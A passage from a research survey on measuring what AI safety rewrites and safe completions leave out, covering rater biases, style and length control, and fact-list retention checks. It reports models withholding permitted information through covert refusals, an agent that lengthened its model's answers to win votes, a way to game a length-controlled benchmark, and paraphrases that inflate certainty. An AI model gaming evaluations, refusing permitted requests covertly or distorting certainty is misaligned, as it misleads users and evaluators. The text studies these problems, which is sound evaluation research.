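The studies so far have compared texts that differ in many ways. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied tone more deliberately. The researchers told language models to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for several kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts they weren't sure of. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

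| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The researchers' figures are rough because each covers about 60 answers at most, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. But the pattern is strong, and it resembles masking, in which the same flaw counts less against an answer when the writing is more attractive.

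The same experiment also varied the complexity of the language, which is closer to fluency than assertiveness is. The researchers found factual errors in 25.0 percent of the simply worded answers and 18.6 percent of the complex ones, while crowdworkers found them in 5.1 and 4.4 percent. The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both kinds of answer, so simple wording doesn't seem to have hidden errors any better than complex wording did.

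The study's ten error types also cover only problems with what an answer says, such as factual mistakes, contradictions and repetition. None covers missing information, so crowdworkers had no category for reporting omissions.

The study did find a halo effect elsewhere. When the researchers showed raters an answer to a different question, the raters correctly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the question doesn't affect whether a statement is true. The experiment didn't test whether smooth prose similarly makes raters less inclined to look for gaps.

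*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured whether people act on confident wording. Bilingual participants saw hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening expressed strong certainty, they relied on the answer about 65 percent of the time on average, ranging from 55 percent in French to 79 percent in Japanese. On a separate set of exam questions, about 15 percent of the GPT-4o answers that expressed strong certainty were wrong.

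Because the answers themselves were hidden, participants could rely only on wording and their own knowledge. The experiment therefore cleanly tests trust in tone, but it can't show whether tone distracts people from flaws they could see. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on plain answers that express no level of certainty. The landlord rewrite is one such answer.

### Easy reading, belief and translation

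Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which a person takes in information. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people short statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily legible statements true somewhat more often. The usual explanation is that familiar things are easy to process, so readers mistake ease for familiarity, which they then take as a sign of truth.

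If this carries over to prose, a smooth rewrite should seem more accurate than a clumsy one with the same facts. It may not, because the experiment varied legibility, which is very different from good writing. The experiment also tested only whether people judged statements to be true, and a rewrite can be true in every sentence and still leave out half of what the user needed.

One possible mechanism for masking is that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, which would lead raters to check clumsy rewrites more thoroughly than smooth ones. A well-known experiment seemed to support this, because people solved more trick maths problems when the problems were in a faint, awkward font. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined the original data with 16 replication attempts and found no effect. Clumsy sentences differ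 from awkward fonts, so masking could still occur, but its proponents can't assume this mechanism.

Studies of machine translation offer evidence about real prose. In the pilot study *Fluency Over Adequacy*, users saw flawed translations among good ones, as they would in everyday use, and reacted more to awkward translations than to inaccurate ones. Popović (2020), in *Relations between Comprehensibility and Adequacy Errors in Machine Translation Output*, found that about 30 percent of major errors of meaning occurred in text that readers could fully understand, and that about 70 percent of omissions were hidden in comprehensible text.

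These results show that readers accept fluent translations that are wrong or incomplete. They don't show that fluency was why readers accepted the omissions, since without the source, a missing clause is just as hard to notice in an awkward sentence. An awkward translation might make readers suspicious enough to ask for the source, but they still wouldn't have noticed the omission itself.

### Whether people are especially poor at spotting omissions

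LLM judges were much better at finding added or altered facts in clinical notes than deleted ones. People may not have the same weakness. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to review and edit AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. According to PCMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors worked through 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained errors.

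The doctors missed most of the errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 participants failed to deal adequately with them. According to Fox and colleagues, doctors caught roughly a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors.

This is weak evidence against the idea that humans in particular overlook omissions. The study used only four flawed drafts, so at least one of the two categories had no more than two examples, and a different choice of errors could have produced a gap in either direction. The study also measured whether doctors fixed a draft, so a doctor who noticed a missing warning but thought it unimportant would count as having missed it.

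People who overlook two thirds of omissions will pass many incomplete answers, even if they overlook other errors just as often. Human ratings of safety rewrites can therefore be too high without fluent prose having influenced the raters.

People do better in some other settings. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside the text found 50.4 percent of omissions. In another study, twelve radiologists found between 42 and 92 percent of the omissions in reports, averaging 61.8 percent. Those omissions were single words that a reader could tell were missing from the report alone, which is easier than noticing that a whole fact is missing. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and none of these figures comes with a false-alarm rate.

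All of these readers were also experts who knew roughly what a complete text should contain. A doctor can notice that a reply lacks a warning because doctors know which warnings matter. Crowdworkers who rate a chatbot's answer on tenancy law or chemistry usually lack that knowledge, so they could well miss more omissions, particularly if they never see the original.

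## What large sets of votes show about length and formatting

Public comparison sites collect far more human judgements than a rating study can. On Compar:IA, which the French government launched in October 2024, a visitor types a question and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model's answers or declaring a tie. Only then does the site show which models produced the answers. The best-known comparison site is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena.

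A rating model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into a ranking. Bradley–Terry has the same form as the formula for reward models, but uses a rating β for each chatbot instead of a score for each answer. Fitting the model finds the ratings that best predict the votes. Sites then rescale the ratings, usually so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

These votes show which surface features are associated with winning when ordinary users choose between answers. They are only indirect evidence about safety rewrites, because they don't compare rewrites with their originals. They have also led to a popular statistical correction for those surface features, which someone evaluating a rewriter might want to use.

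### Style control

The correction comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that started Chatbot Arena. It adds differences in style to the rating formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The four z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, lists and bold text. The procedure estimates the γ coefficients and the ratings together from the votes. The new ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched on all four features.

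Each difference is relative, calculated as (a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the two answers' values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then standardized the differences, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally rated models, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the longer answer's predicted chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent. Adjusting for these features moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Arena later added a similar control for how positive an answer sounds.

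### What wins votes on the French site

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA. They measured only the text that was visible when the user voted, and added language features such as readability and vocabulary variety. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature changed the odds of winning, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers.

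| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

An 11 percent rise in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50 to 52.6 percent, so these effects are modest. Most of them shrink when other features are added to the formula, because long answers also tend to have more lists and bold text. In the last column, the coefficient for lists is too small to distinguish from zero. The coefficients aren't comparable with those from Chatbot Arena, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized plain differences instead of relative ones.

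Bold text and vocabulary variety held up best. Vocabulary variety is the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, and it hardly depends on an answer's total length. It may not be purely stylistic, since an answer that names specific things probably uses more different words than one that repeats generalities. If so, adjusting for it could hide the vagueness that safety rewrites introduce.

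Readability formulas and average sentence length added little. They are the closest measures of fluency here, but they are crude because they mostly reflect word and sentence length. An earlier version of the analysis included a more direct measure, based on how predictable the text is to a language model, and it added nothing beyond length and readability. This is some evidence against a strong preference for fluent prose. But most current chatbots write smoothly, so the votes probably include few comparisons between fluent and clumsy answers.

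Length mattered much more when the answers were short. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6 percent among shorter answers and by 6.3 percent among longer ones. An edit that cuts a long answer to medium length may therefore lose fewer votes than one that turns a short answer into a very short one. Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. Its effect was 15.8 percent after a single question and 3.1 percent after several. Users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that they learn to ignore formatting.

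### Whether adjusted rankings track ability better

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places and gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48. If the adjustment removed only bias, the new ranking should agree better with tests of ability that don't rely on votes.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven measures of ability. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, and adjusting for everything lowered it with six. For the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, they could match 38 models. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjustment for formatting, and 0.635 after the full adjustment. With only 10 to 38 models per comparison, each of these changes could be due to chance, so they don't show that adjustment makes the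 ranking worse. They also give no sign that it makes the ranking a better guide to ability.

One possible reason is that better models also format more. A model's average use of bold, lists and headers correlated with its raw rating at 0.60. That could mean formatting wins votes or that good models organise their answers well, and we can't tell which from the votes alone. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, since neither is clearly right.

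### Coefficients that change from one set of votes to the next

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller experiment that used the same relative differences as LMSYS, so its coefficients are easier to compare. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the assistants in blind votes. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model and trained it further, and people voted again.

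| Feature | *RSI Arena*, first stage | *RSI Arena*, second stage | Chatbot Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 | 0.024 |
| Bold | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |

The *RSI Arena* estimates come from 795 and 1,096 votes in its two stages, and their margins of error are wide. In the first stage, the 95 percent interval for length runs from −0.036 to 0.370. Even so, list items had a much larger coefficient in both stages than lists had in 2024. The effect of bold disappeared between stages, although the interface was the same and the votes were only days apart. A length or formatting coefficient from one site may not hold for other voters or other answers.

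Without any adjustment, the longer answer won 72 percent of decisive votes in the first stage. Its share was 57 percent when the two answers were close in length and rose to 81 percent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of the agents noticed this pattern, and one concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and set out to make its model write more.

The largest gain came from the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against a reference model from NVIDIA shrank from 207 points to 35. Both deficits already account for length and formatting, so a simple preference for longer text doesn't easily explain the gain. The longer answers may have contained content that the short ones lacked, though the adjustment may also miss some of the effect of such a large change in length. Another model's median answer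 fell from 519 tokens to 305, and that model stayed level with the reference.

### Longer answers may contain more

An association between length and winning is evidence of bias only if the extra text adds nothing. LMSYS acknowledged this with the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked voters for their reasons. Users submitted their own data and compared reports by two AI agents, casting 2,038 votes. The most common reason was "More complete", cited in 60.9 percent of the 1,751 votes that gave a reason. The report with more words won 68.3 percent of the time, but word count no longer had a clear association with winning once the analysis included the numbers of figures and tables, the running time and other features. Length therefore seems to have stood in for what the longer reports contained.

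Figures can also be decoration. In 37 comparisons, three LLM judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in only 40.5 percent of these comparisons. Some of the votes for completeness may have gone to reports that only looked complete.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that LLM judges were less likely to prefer an answer when it was pasted three times, and more likely to prefer one written in response to a request for more detail. They concluded that length affects the judges' preferences mainly through the amount of information in the answer. Their measure of information was statistical and didn't check whether the extra detail was useful.

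There is also evidence that style itself affects less careful judgements. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well preference models predicted three sets of judgements, with and without adjusting for style. The adjustment made a substantial difference for Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4 labels, but very little for labels from trained experts. Some of that difference may arise because the three sets contained different questions and answers. Longer answers probably win votes partly because they contain more content and partly because people like the look of a full answer, though nobody has measured how much each reason contributes.

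### Length control for LLM judges

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, adjusted its win rates much as style control adjusts votes. They fitted a formula with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

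Adjusting for length made the benchmark harder to manipulate. Before the adjustment, one GPT-4 model won 22.9 percent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 percent when told to be detailed. After it, the figures were 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the adjusted benchmark predicts public votes better, but weaker evidence that it measures quality better, because voters have their own preferences about style.

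Dubois and colleagues also found a way to game the length-controlled win rate. They cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9 percent because the formula attributed the bad results to shortness and then removed the effect of shortness. They added a penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw rate.

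### Why length control can hide what a rewrite removed

A safety rewrite can produce the same error without anyone trying to cheat. When a rewriter deletes facts, the answer gets shorter, so the length term includes some or all of the penalty for the missing facts. Setting that term to zero then hides the harm that the evaluation was supposed to measure.

Suppose voters have no length bias and care only about permitted facts. Each missing fact lowers the number inside σ by 0.25, and each fact takes 25 words to state. A rewriter edits three answers, and voters compare each rewrite with its original.

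| Answer | Facts lost | Words lost | Votes for the rewrite | After length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 50 | 38% | 50% |
| Second | 4 | 100 | 27% | 50% |
| Third | 6 | 150 | 18% | 50% |

An analyst who doesn't count facts fits a formula with terms for the rewriter and the difference in word count. A penalty of 0.01 per missing word fits every result exactly, which leaves nothing for the rewriter term to explain. The analyst wrongly concludes both that voters dislike short answers and that the rewrites are otherwise as good as the originals.

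Real facts vary in length and real answers contain padding, so the error would usually be partial. If the analyst instead borrowed a coefficient of 0.005 per word from other votes, the second rewrite would score 38 percent, as if it had lost two facts rather than four. The adjustment would be the same if the missing 100 words had been filler.

Statisticians call length a mediator here, meaning a step through which a cause has its effect. Removing facts shortens an answer, and shorter answers tend to get fewer votes. Controlling for a mediator is reasonable when the analyst wants to exclude the effect that passes through it, as Dubois and colleagues did for models that pad their answers. For rewrites, much of the effect excluded this way may come from the lost information itself.

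Raw scores are also biased if judges react to length. When voters favour long answers, the raw score exaggerates how much usefulness an answer loses from missing facts, and the length-adjusted score understates it. The true loss lies between the two, as long as nothing else about the text has changed. When a judge penalises length, as several newer LLM judges did with padded answers, both scores understate the loss. A gain in fluency could hide more of the loss, and length control does not correct for that.

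Reward models trained to ignore length show similar side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two such methods, both of which more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some reward models trained to resist verbosity came to prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones.

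Controls for formatting can fail in the same way. If a rewrite keeps six facts from a list of ten, a control for the number of list items offsets part of the penalty for the four missing facts. LMSYS also suggests words associated with refusal as a possible style feature. For a safety rewrite, controlling for those words would treat declining the request as a matter of style and could reduce the penalty for a covert refusal. An analyst can instead count refusals separately, using a classifier like the one *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) applied to nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons.

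## Ways to measure retained content apart from style

An evaluator has to compare a safety rewrite's content with the original's to find out what was lost, because a statistical control for length can't distinguish a deleted fact from deleted padding. Measures for this comparison range from counting shared words, which is the crudest, to checking facts one at a time, which is the most dependable.

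### Shared words and overall similarity

Word overlap is the share of the original's words that also appear in the rewrite. The table shows this share for three facts from the landlord example, ignoring words like "the" and "by".

| Fact in the original | Main words found in the rewrite | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| The housing department lists code violations by address | 5 of 6 | yes |
| That list gives the date of each repair | 0 of 4 | yes |
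| The index also shows suits by tenants to recover deposits | 2 of 6 | no |

The rewrite keeps the repair dates, as "when it was repaired", but they score zero. The fact about deposit suits is lost, yet it scores higher because "shows" and "tenants" appear elsewhere. Treating "repair" and "repaired" as the same word would help a little, but no rule about word endings matches "date" with "when". Word overlap also depends on style. A rewriter that turns terse notes into good sentences changes more words than one that copies them, so it scores lower even if both keep the same facts.

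Embeddings cope better with rewording. The evaluator embeds the original as one list of numbers, a, and the rewrite as another, b, and computes their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. This is the similarity that Hu and colleagues reported for their rewrites, under the name "content preservation".

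The weakness is that a single number represents the whole text. In a simple model, each of the twelve items in the landlord answer adds its own direction, with equal weight and no overlap. A rewrite that keeps k of the twelve items has a similarity of √(k/12). Removing only the two private details gives 0.91. The actual rewrite keeps six items and gets 0.71. But a rewrite that deleted six permitted facts and kept both private details would also get 0.71, so the score doesn't distinguish required removals from the loss of permitted facts. Real sentences on one subject overlap a good deal, so each deletion lowers the similarity even less. A missing phone number or an added "not" may hardly change it.

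### Entailment models and questions

An entailment model takes two passages and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. To measure retention, the evaluator enters the rewrite as the first passage and one statement from the original as the second. A rewrite that says "Lists each code violation and when it was repaired" implies that the list gives repair dates, so that fact now counts as kept. If a rewrite claimed that the landlord doesn't have to show the fire-safety certificate, the model should report a contradiction.

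Measuring retained content means testing whether the rewrite implies each sentence of the source. Checks for invented content test the reverse, whether the source implies each sentence of the rewrite. A rewrite consisting of one sentence supported by the source would score perfectly on such a check, even though it omits the rest of the source.

Entailment scores are also less reliable when a sentence is a poor unit to score. For example, "The index also shows suits by tenants to recover deposits" means little without the sentence before it. And if a sentence contains two facts and the rewrite keeps only one, the whole sentence is scored as not entailed.

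Question answering comes closer to measuring what a user can get out of the text. One model writes questions from the original, such as where to look up eviction suits, and another answers them from the rewrite alone. The retention score is the share of correct answers. But the answering model can also draw on its own knowledge. It could easily guess that eviction suits are in court records, which would hide the loss of the court index. An evaluator can ask the same questions without the text and drop those the model answers correctly, but this may exclude facts the user didn't know. Loosely worded questions can also hide a loss. The rewrite contains a good answer to "Where can I check the landlord's record?" even without the court index.

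### A fact list with a presence check for each fact

A fact list avoids most of these problems because it fixes in advance what the evaluator looks for. The procedure below adapts the one Fox and colleagues used for clinical notes, adding the second step because a safety rewrite is supposed to remove some of the original content.

1. List the facts in the original without seeing the rewrite. Each item should state one fact, make sense by itself and come with a short supporting quote. Someone who has already read the rewrite may list only what it kept.
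2. Use the policy to mark each fact as required removal or permitted, still without seeing the rewrite. Split any item that mixes the two.
3. Grade the importance of each permitted fact by a written rubric.
4. Check each fact against the rewrite with its own yes-or-no question. Ask for a quote with every yes, and look again at every no.
5. Report content retention and failed removals as separate numbers, and name the missing facts.

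The landlord rewrite keeps six of the ten permitted facts, so its content retention is 60 percent. It removes both private details, so it has no failed removals. If the rewriter had left the mobile number in, one of the two removals would have failed, but retention would still be 60 percent. Combining the two measures into one score would let good removal make up for lost facts, or good retention make up for failed removals.

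Counting facts equally treats the landlord's office number as being worth as much as the eviction suits. A weighted version gives each fact i a weight wᵢ:

weighted retention = (sum of wᵢ over the facts kept) / (sum of wᵢ over all permitted facts).

Suppose critical facts have a weight of 3, supporting facts 2 and peripheral facts 1. The eviction suits, the deposit suits and the code violations are critical because any of them could stop the tenant from signing. The supporting facts are the licence, the business register, the fire-safety certificate and the free lease review. The repair dates, the office number and the advice to ask current tenants are peripheral.

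| Grade | Weight | Facts in the original | Facts kept | Points kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 9 |
| Supporting | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 of 8 |
| Peripheral | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 | 11 of 20 |

Weighted retention is 55 percent, slightly below the plain figure because the rewrite lost two of the three critical facts. The weights are a matter of choice, and if critical facts weighed 10 instead of 3, the same rewrite would score 18 of 41, or 44 percent. The number of critical facts lost is also worth reporting because it doesn't depend on the weights.

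The retention figure also depends on how the list of facts is written. If someone had written the eviction and deposit suits as a single fact about the court index, the rewrite would have kept six of nine facts, or 67 percent. Marking the office number as a required removal would also give six of nine. For one set of consultations, human authors had listed 24.1 required facts on average, and the model that Fox and colleagues used listed 42.4. A second pass kept only facts whose absence a competent clinician would call a deficiency, which lowered the model's average to 32.6. Retention figures from different lists are hard to compare, so a comparison of several rewriters should use one list for all of them.

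### Agreeing on what is important

Importance grades are only useful if different graders give similar ones. When two models from the same family graded 171 clinical details without a written rubric, their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same grade 66 percent of the time, but most of that agreement could have come from chance. The disagreement was also lopsided. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

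Two models from different families graded 683 details with a rubric and agreed with a kappa of 0.66. Under the rubric, a detail is critical if an error in it would plausibly change what the next clinician does or would remove a safety net, such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if the error would only weaken the record, and peripheral otherwise. Graders who are torn between two grades choose the lower one.

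The rubric probably doesn't account for the whole rise in kappa from 0.18 to 0.66, because the graders and the details also changed. In a design closer to the original comparison, kappa with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement. The rubric also made grading more severe. One model family graded 64 percent of the details as critical with the rubric and 51 percent without it.

Independent evidence for the rubric is limited but encouraging. A clinician with no other part in the study applied it to 12 findings, matched the existing grade on nine, and differed by one grade on the other three. A version for the landlord example could ask whether the tenant would plausibly act differently without the fact. That question is easier to answer consistently than "how important is this?", though graders would still need worked examples for each subject.

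### How well listing and checking works

On the notes with one deleted fact, Fox and colleagues tried two ways of listing facts and then checking them. The first is a pipeline that extracts facts from the transcript, grades them, and checks each against the note. It flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second is the single list-then-check prompt from their earlier GEPA search, now allowed to reason, and it flags any note that the judge scores below 10 out of 10.

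The table compares both with the best of the eight ordinary judges. The last two columns apply the rates to the earlier clinic example, in which 200 of 1,000 notes lack an important fact.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 17 | 52 |
| Pipeline with separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 49 | 22 |
| Single prompt that lists, then checks | 36.9% | 6.2% | 74 | 50 |

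The pipeline and the single prompt are both clearly better than an ordinary judge at detecting omissions, but they still miss most of them. They do better on critical facts, where the pipeline detected 39.7 percent of deletions and the single prompt 58.9 percent. The pipeline costs about ten times as much, at $0.45 a note against $0.046. However, its flags identify the missing fact, such as a clindamycin allergy, so a doctor can look for it without rereading the whole note.

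Both methods miss most deletions when the note restates the deleted fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. This matters less for a safety rewrite, because a presence check should count a fact as kept if the answer still states it in another paragraph.

The improvement comes mostly from checking facts separately. On a held-out set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.570. Adding the fact list to its prompt raised that to 0.634, and letting it reason as well raised it to 0.699. A pipeline that returned a separate verdict for each fact reached 0.786 without any reasoning. Evidently, a missing fact can leave a judge's overall score unchanged even when the list is in its prompt.

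Averaging the verdicts discards much of this information. Average coverage was only slightly lower for notes with an omission (0.929) than for intact notes (0.953), because one missing fact among about 38 has little effect on an average. A threshold on the average detected 7.6 percent of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1 percent. Using the same verdicts to flag any missing critical fact detected 20.6 percent.

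The intact notes should have scored 1 but scored 0.953, so a rewrite that scores 95 percent retention may have lost nothing. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline. One option is to score the original against its own fact list. A careful paraphrase that keeps every fact is a better baseline, because a checker can match the original to the list almost word for word, which it can't do with a rewrite.

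The clinical results warrant some caution. The pipeline lists facts from the transcript much as the researchers did when they built the test, which could favour it. A cruder fact-checking recipe with its own prompts separated intact from flawed notes about equally well, so the similarity is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But that recipe checked about 62 unfiltered facts per consultation and flagged 98.7 percent of intact notes, which shows that performance depends heavily on the quality of the list and the rule for flagging. Fox and colleagues also chose both methods' flagging rules after seeing some of the results.

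Both methods flagged far more notes, with and without omissions, when run on real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7 percent of notes with a verified omission and 22.4 percent of cleared ones, while the single prompt flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2 percent of notes with a verified omission and 5.2 percent of cleared ones, so a threshold chosen on artificial deletions needs resetting before use on real texts.

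Listing the content to check should be easier for safety rewrites than for clinical notes in one respect. Much of a consultation transcript doesn't belong in a note, so someone has to decide what does. An original AI answer contains only what was presented to the user, so the list can follow it. The harder step is marking what the policy requires the rewriter to remove, which the clinical experiments didn't test.

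### Checklists for answers that have no original

A safe completion has no original answer to compare it with, so an evaluator can instead list what the user needed to know. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Useless but Safe?* for 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student's question about how to impersonate a public figure on social media.

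Each checklist began with five models answering the request with its harmless purpose in mind. A safety classifier discarded harmful answers. Another model broke the remaining answers into yes-or-no items, each about one piece of information, and merged the duplicates. A last filter removed items that could help someone do harm. The average checklist had 18 items. A judge then checked each answer against each item separately, much as in a presence check. The score was the share of items the answer satisfied.

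When the 14 tested models received only the harmful-looking request, they satisfied 10.5 to 37.6 percent of the items. When the request also stated its purpose, the range was 25.1 to 72.1 percent. The models could therefore have provided much of the information they left out. Counting refusals would not have detected these omissions in answers that looked cooperative.

A checklist of needs can also score a rewrite, but it measures how many of the user's needs the rewrite meets, not how much of the original answer it retains. Suppose the tenant's question has an 18-item checklist and the original answer satisfies ten items. The landlord rewrite satisfies six, so the score falls from 56 to 33 percent. A different rewrite might drop the same four facts but add four other items from the list. It would score 56 percent, like the original, while retaining only 60 percent of the original's content.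 The user may be just as well off, but someone trying to fix the rewriter needs to know that it still deleted permitted content.

A checklist can include only points that appear in at least one of the five models' answers. If all five leave out the court index, no answer loses points for omitting it. Some of the tested models also helped write the checklists, which Zheng and colleagues acknowledge could favour those models.

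### Labels for how much of a request an answer fulfils

Many evaluations use a few broad labels instead of a list. In *Health-ORSC-Bench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model label answers to health questions as No Value, Safety Education, Partial Answer or Full Answer. Their safe completion rate is the share of answers labeled Partial Answer or Full Answer. The landlord rewrite would probably count as a partial answer, as would a version with one fact or with nine, so all three would add the same amount to the rate.

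The same benchmark measures refusals by searching for typical phrases. GPT-5 refused 66.8 percent of the hardest harmless prompts by that measure, yet Zhang and colleagues also place it among the models with high safe completion rates. Some of its answers probably counted as both refusals and safe completions, for instance because they declined one part of the request and answered the rest.

Refusal detectors that check only the opening of an answer can flag useful answers and miss real refusals. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses embeddings to compare the opening with stock refusals and ignores the rest of the answer. This method could count an answer as a refusal if it begins "I'm sorry, but I can't share private details" and then gives all ten permitted facts. It would also miss an answer that opens cooperatively but then withholds the requested information.

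Detecting refusals by their wording may become harder. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained models on explanations of why a request is harmful, with the refusal sentence removed. When asked how to blow up a house, one of these models declined without an explicit refusal, replying that doing so is illegal and dangerous and urging the user to follow the law.

Finer labels help with this. *OR-Bench* (2024), a widely used test of unnecessary refusals, describes refusal as "a false binary" and asks for more detailed definitions. Its classifier separates direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the same three labels but combines both kinds of refusal in its results. Kim and Kim have a label for "pseudo-compliance", which covers partial refusals and overly cautious answers, and their judge agreed well with people (kappa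 0.81). Such a label is good for counting covert refusals, but it can't show which facts a genuine rewrite lost.

### Additions and changes of certainty

A fact list covers only what was in the original, so checking a rewrite against it can't reveal anything the rewriter made up. In the clinical test, the pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661 on notes with added or altered facts, compared with 0.939 for the best ordinary judge. An evaluator therefore also needs an ordinary judge to check for unsupported statements.

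A rewrite can also keep a fact but change how certain it sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a radiology report that gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. Both versions would pass a presence check for whether the text mentions the disease as an explanation.

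Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with the original, with neither labeled, and chose the one that expressed more certainty. It judged every pair in both orders, and a pair counted as unchanged if it chose a different one each time. The table gives the share of rewrites in which certainty changed.

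| Task | Lowest of five models | Highest of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewrite the finding as news | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplify the sentence for a patient | 12.5% | 26.8% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. This imbalance is better evidence than the totals for changed certainty, which include slight changes and the judge's mistakes, because random mistakes should raise and lower the rating about equally often. People don't agree closely on such comparisons either, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only about 0.25 among 129 annotators. The judge model's verdicts still followed the average human judgement more closely than a typical annotator's did, with a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34.

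The shifts can also build up. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. A system that keeps rewriting an answer until it passes a safety check could have the same problem if each attempt starts from the previous one. But none of these tasks involved a safety policy. A safety rewriter may well turn plain statements into cautious ones instead, which would make permitted facts less useful without deleting any.

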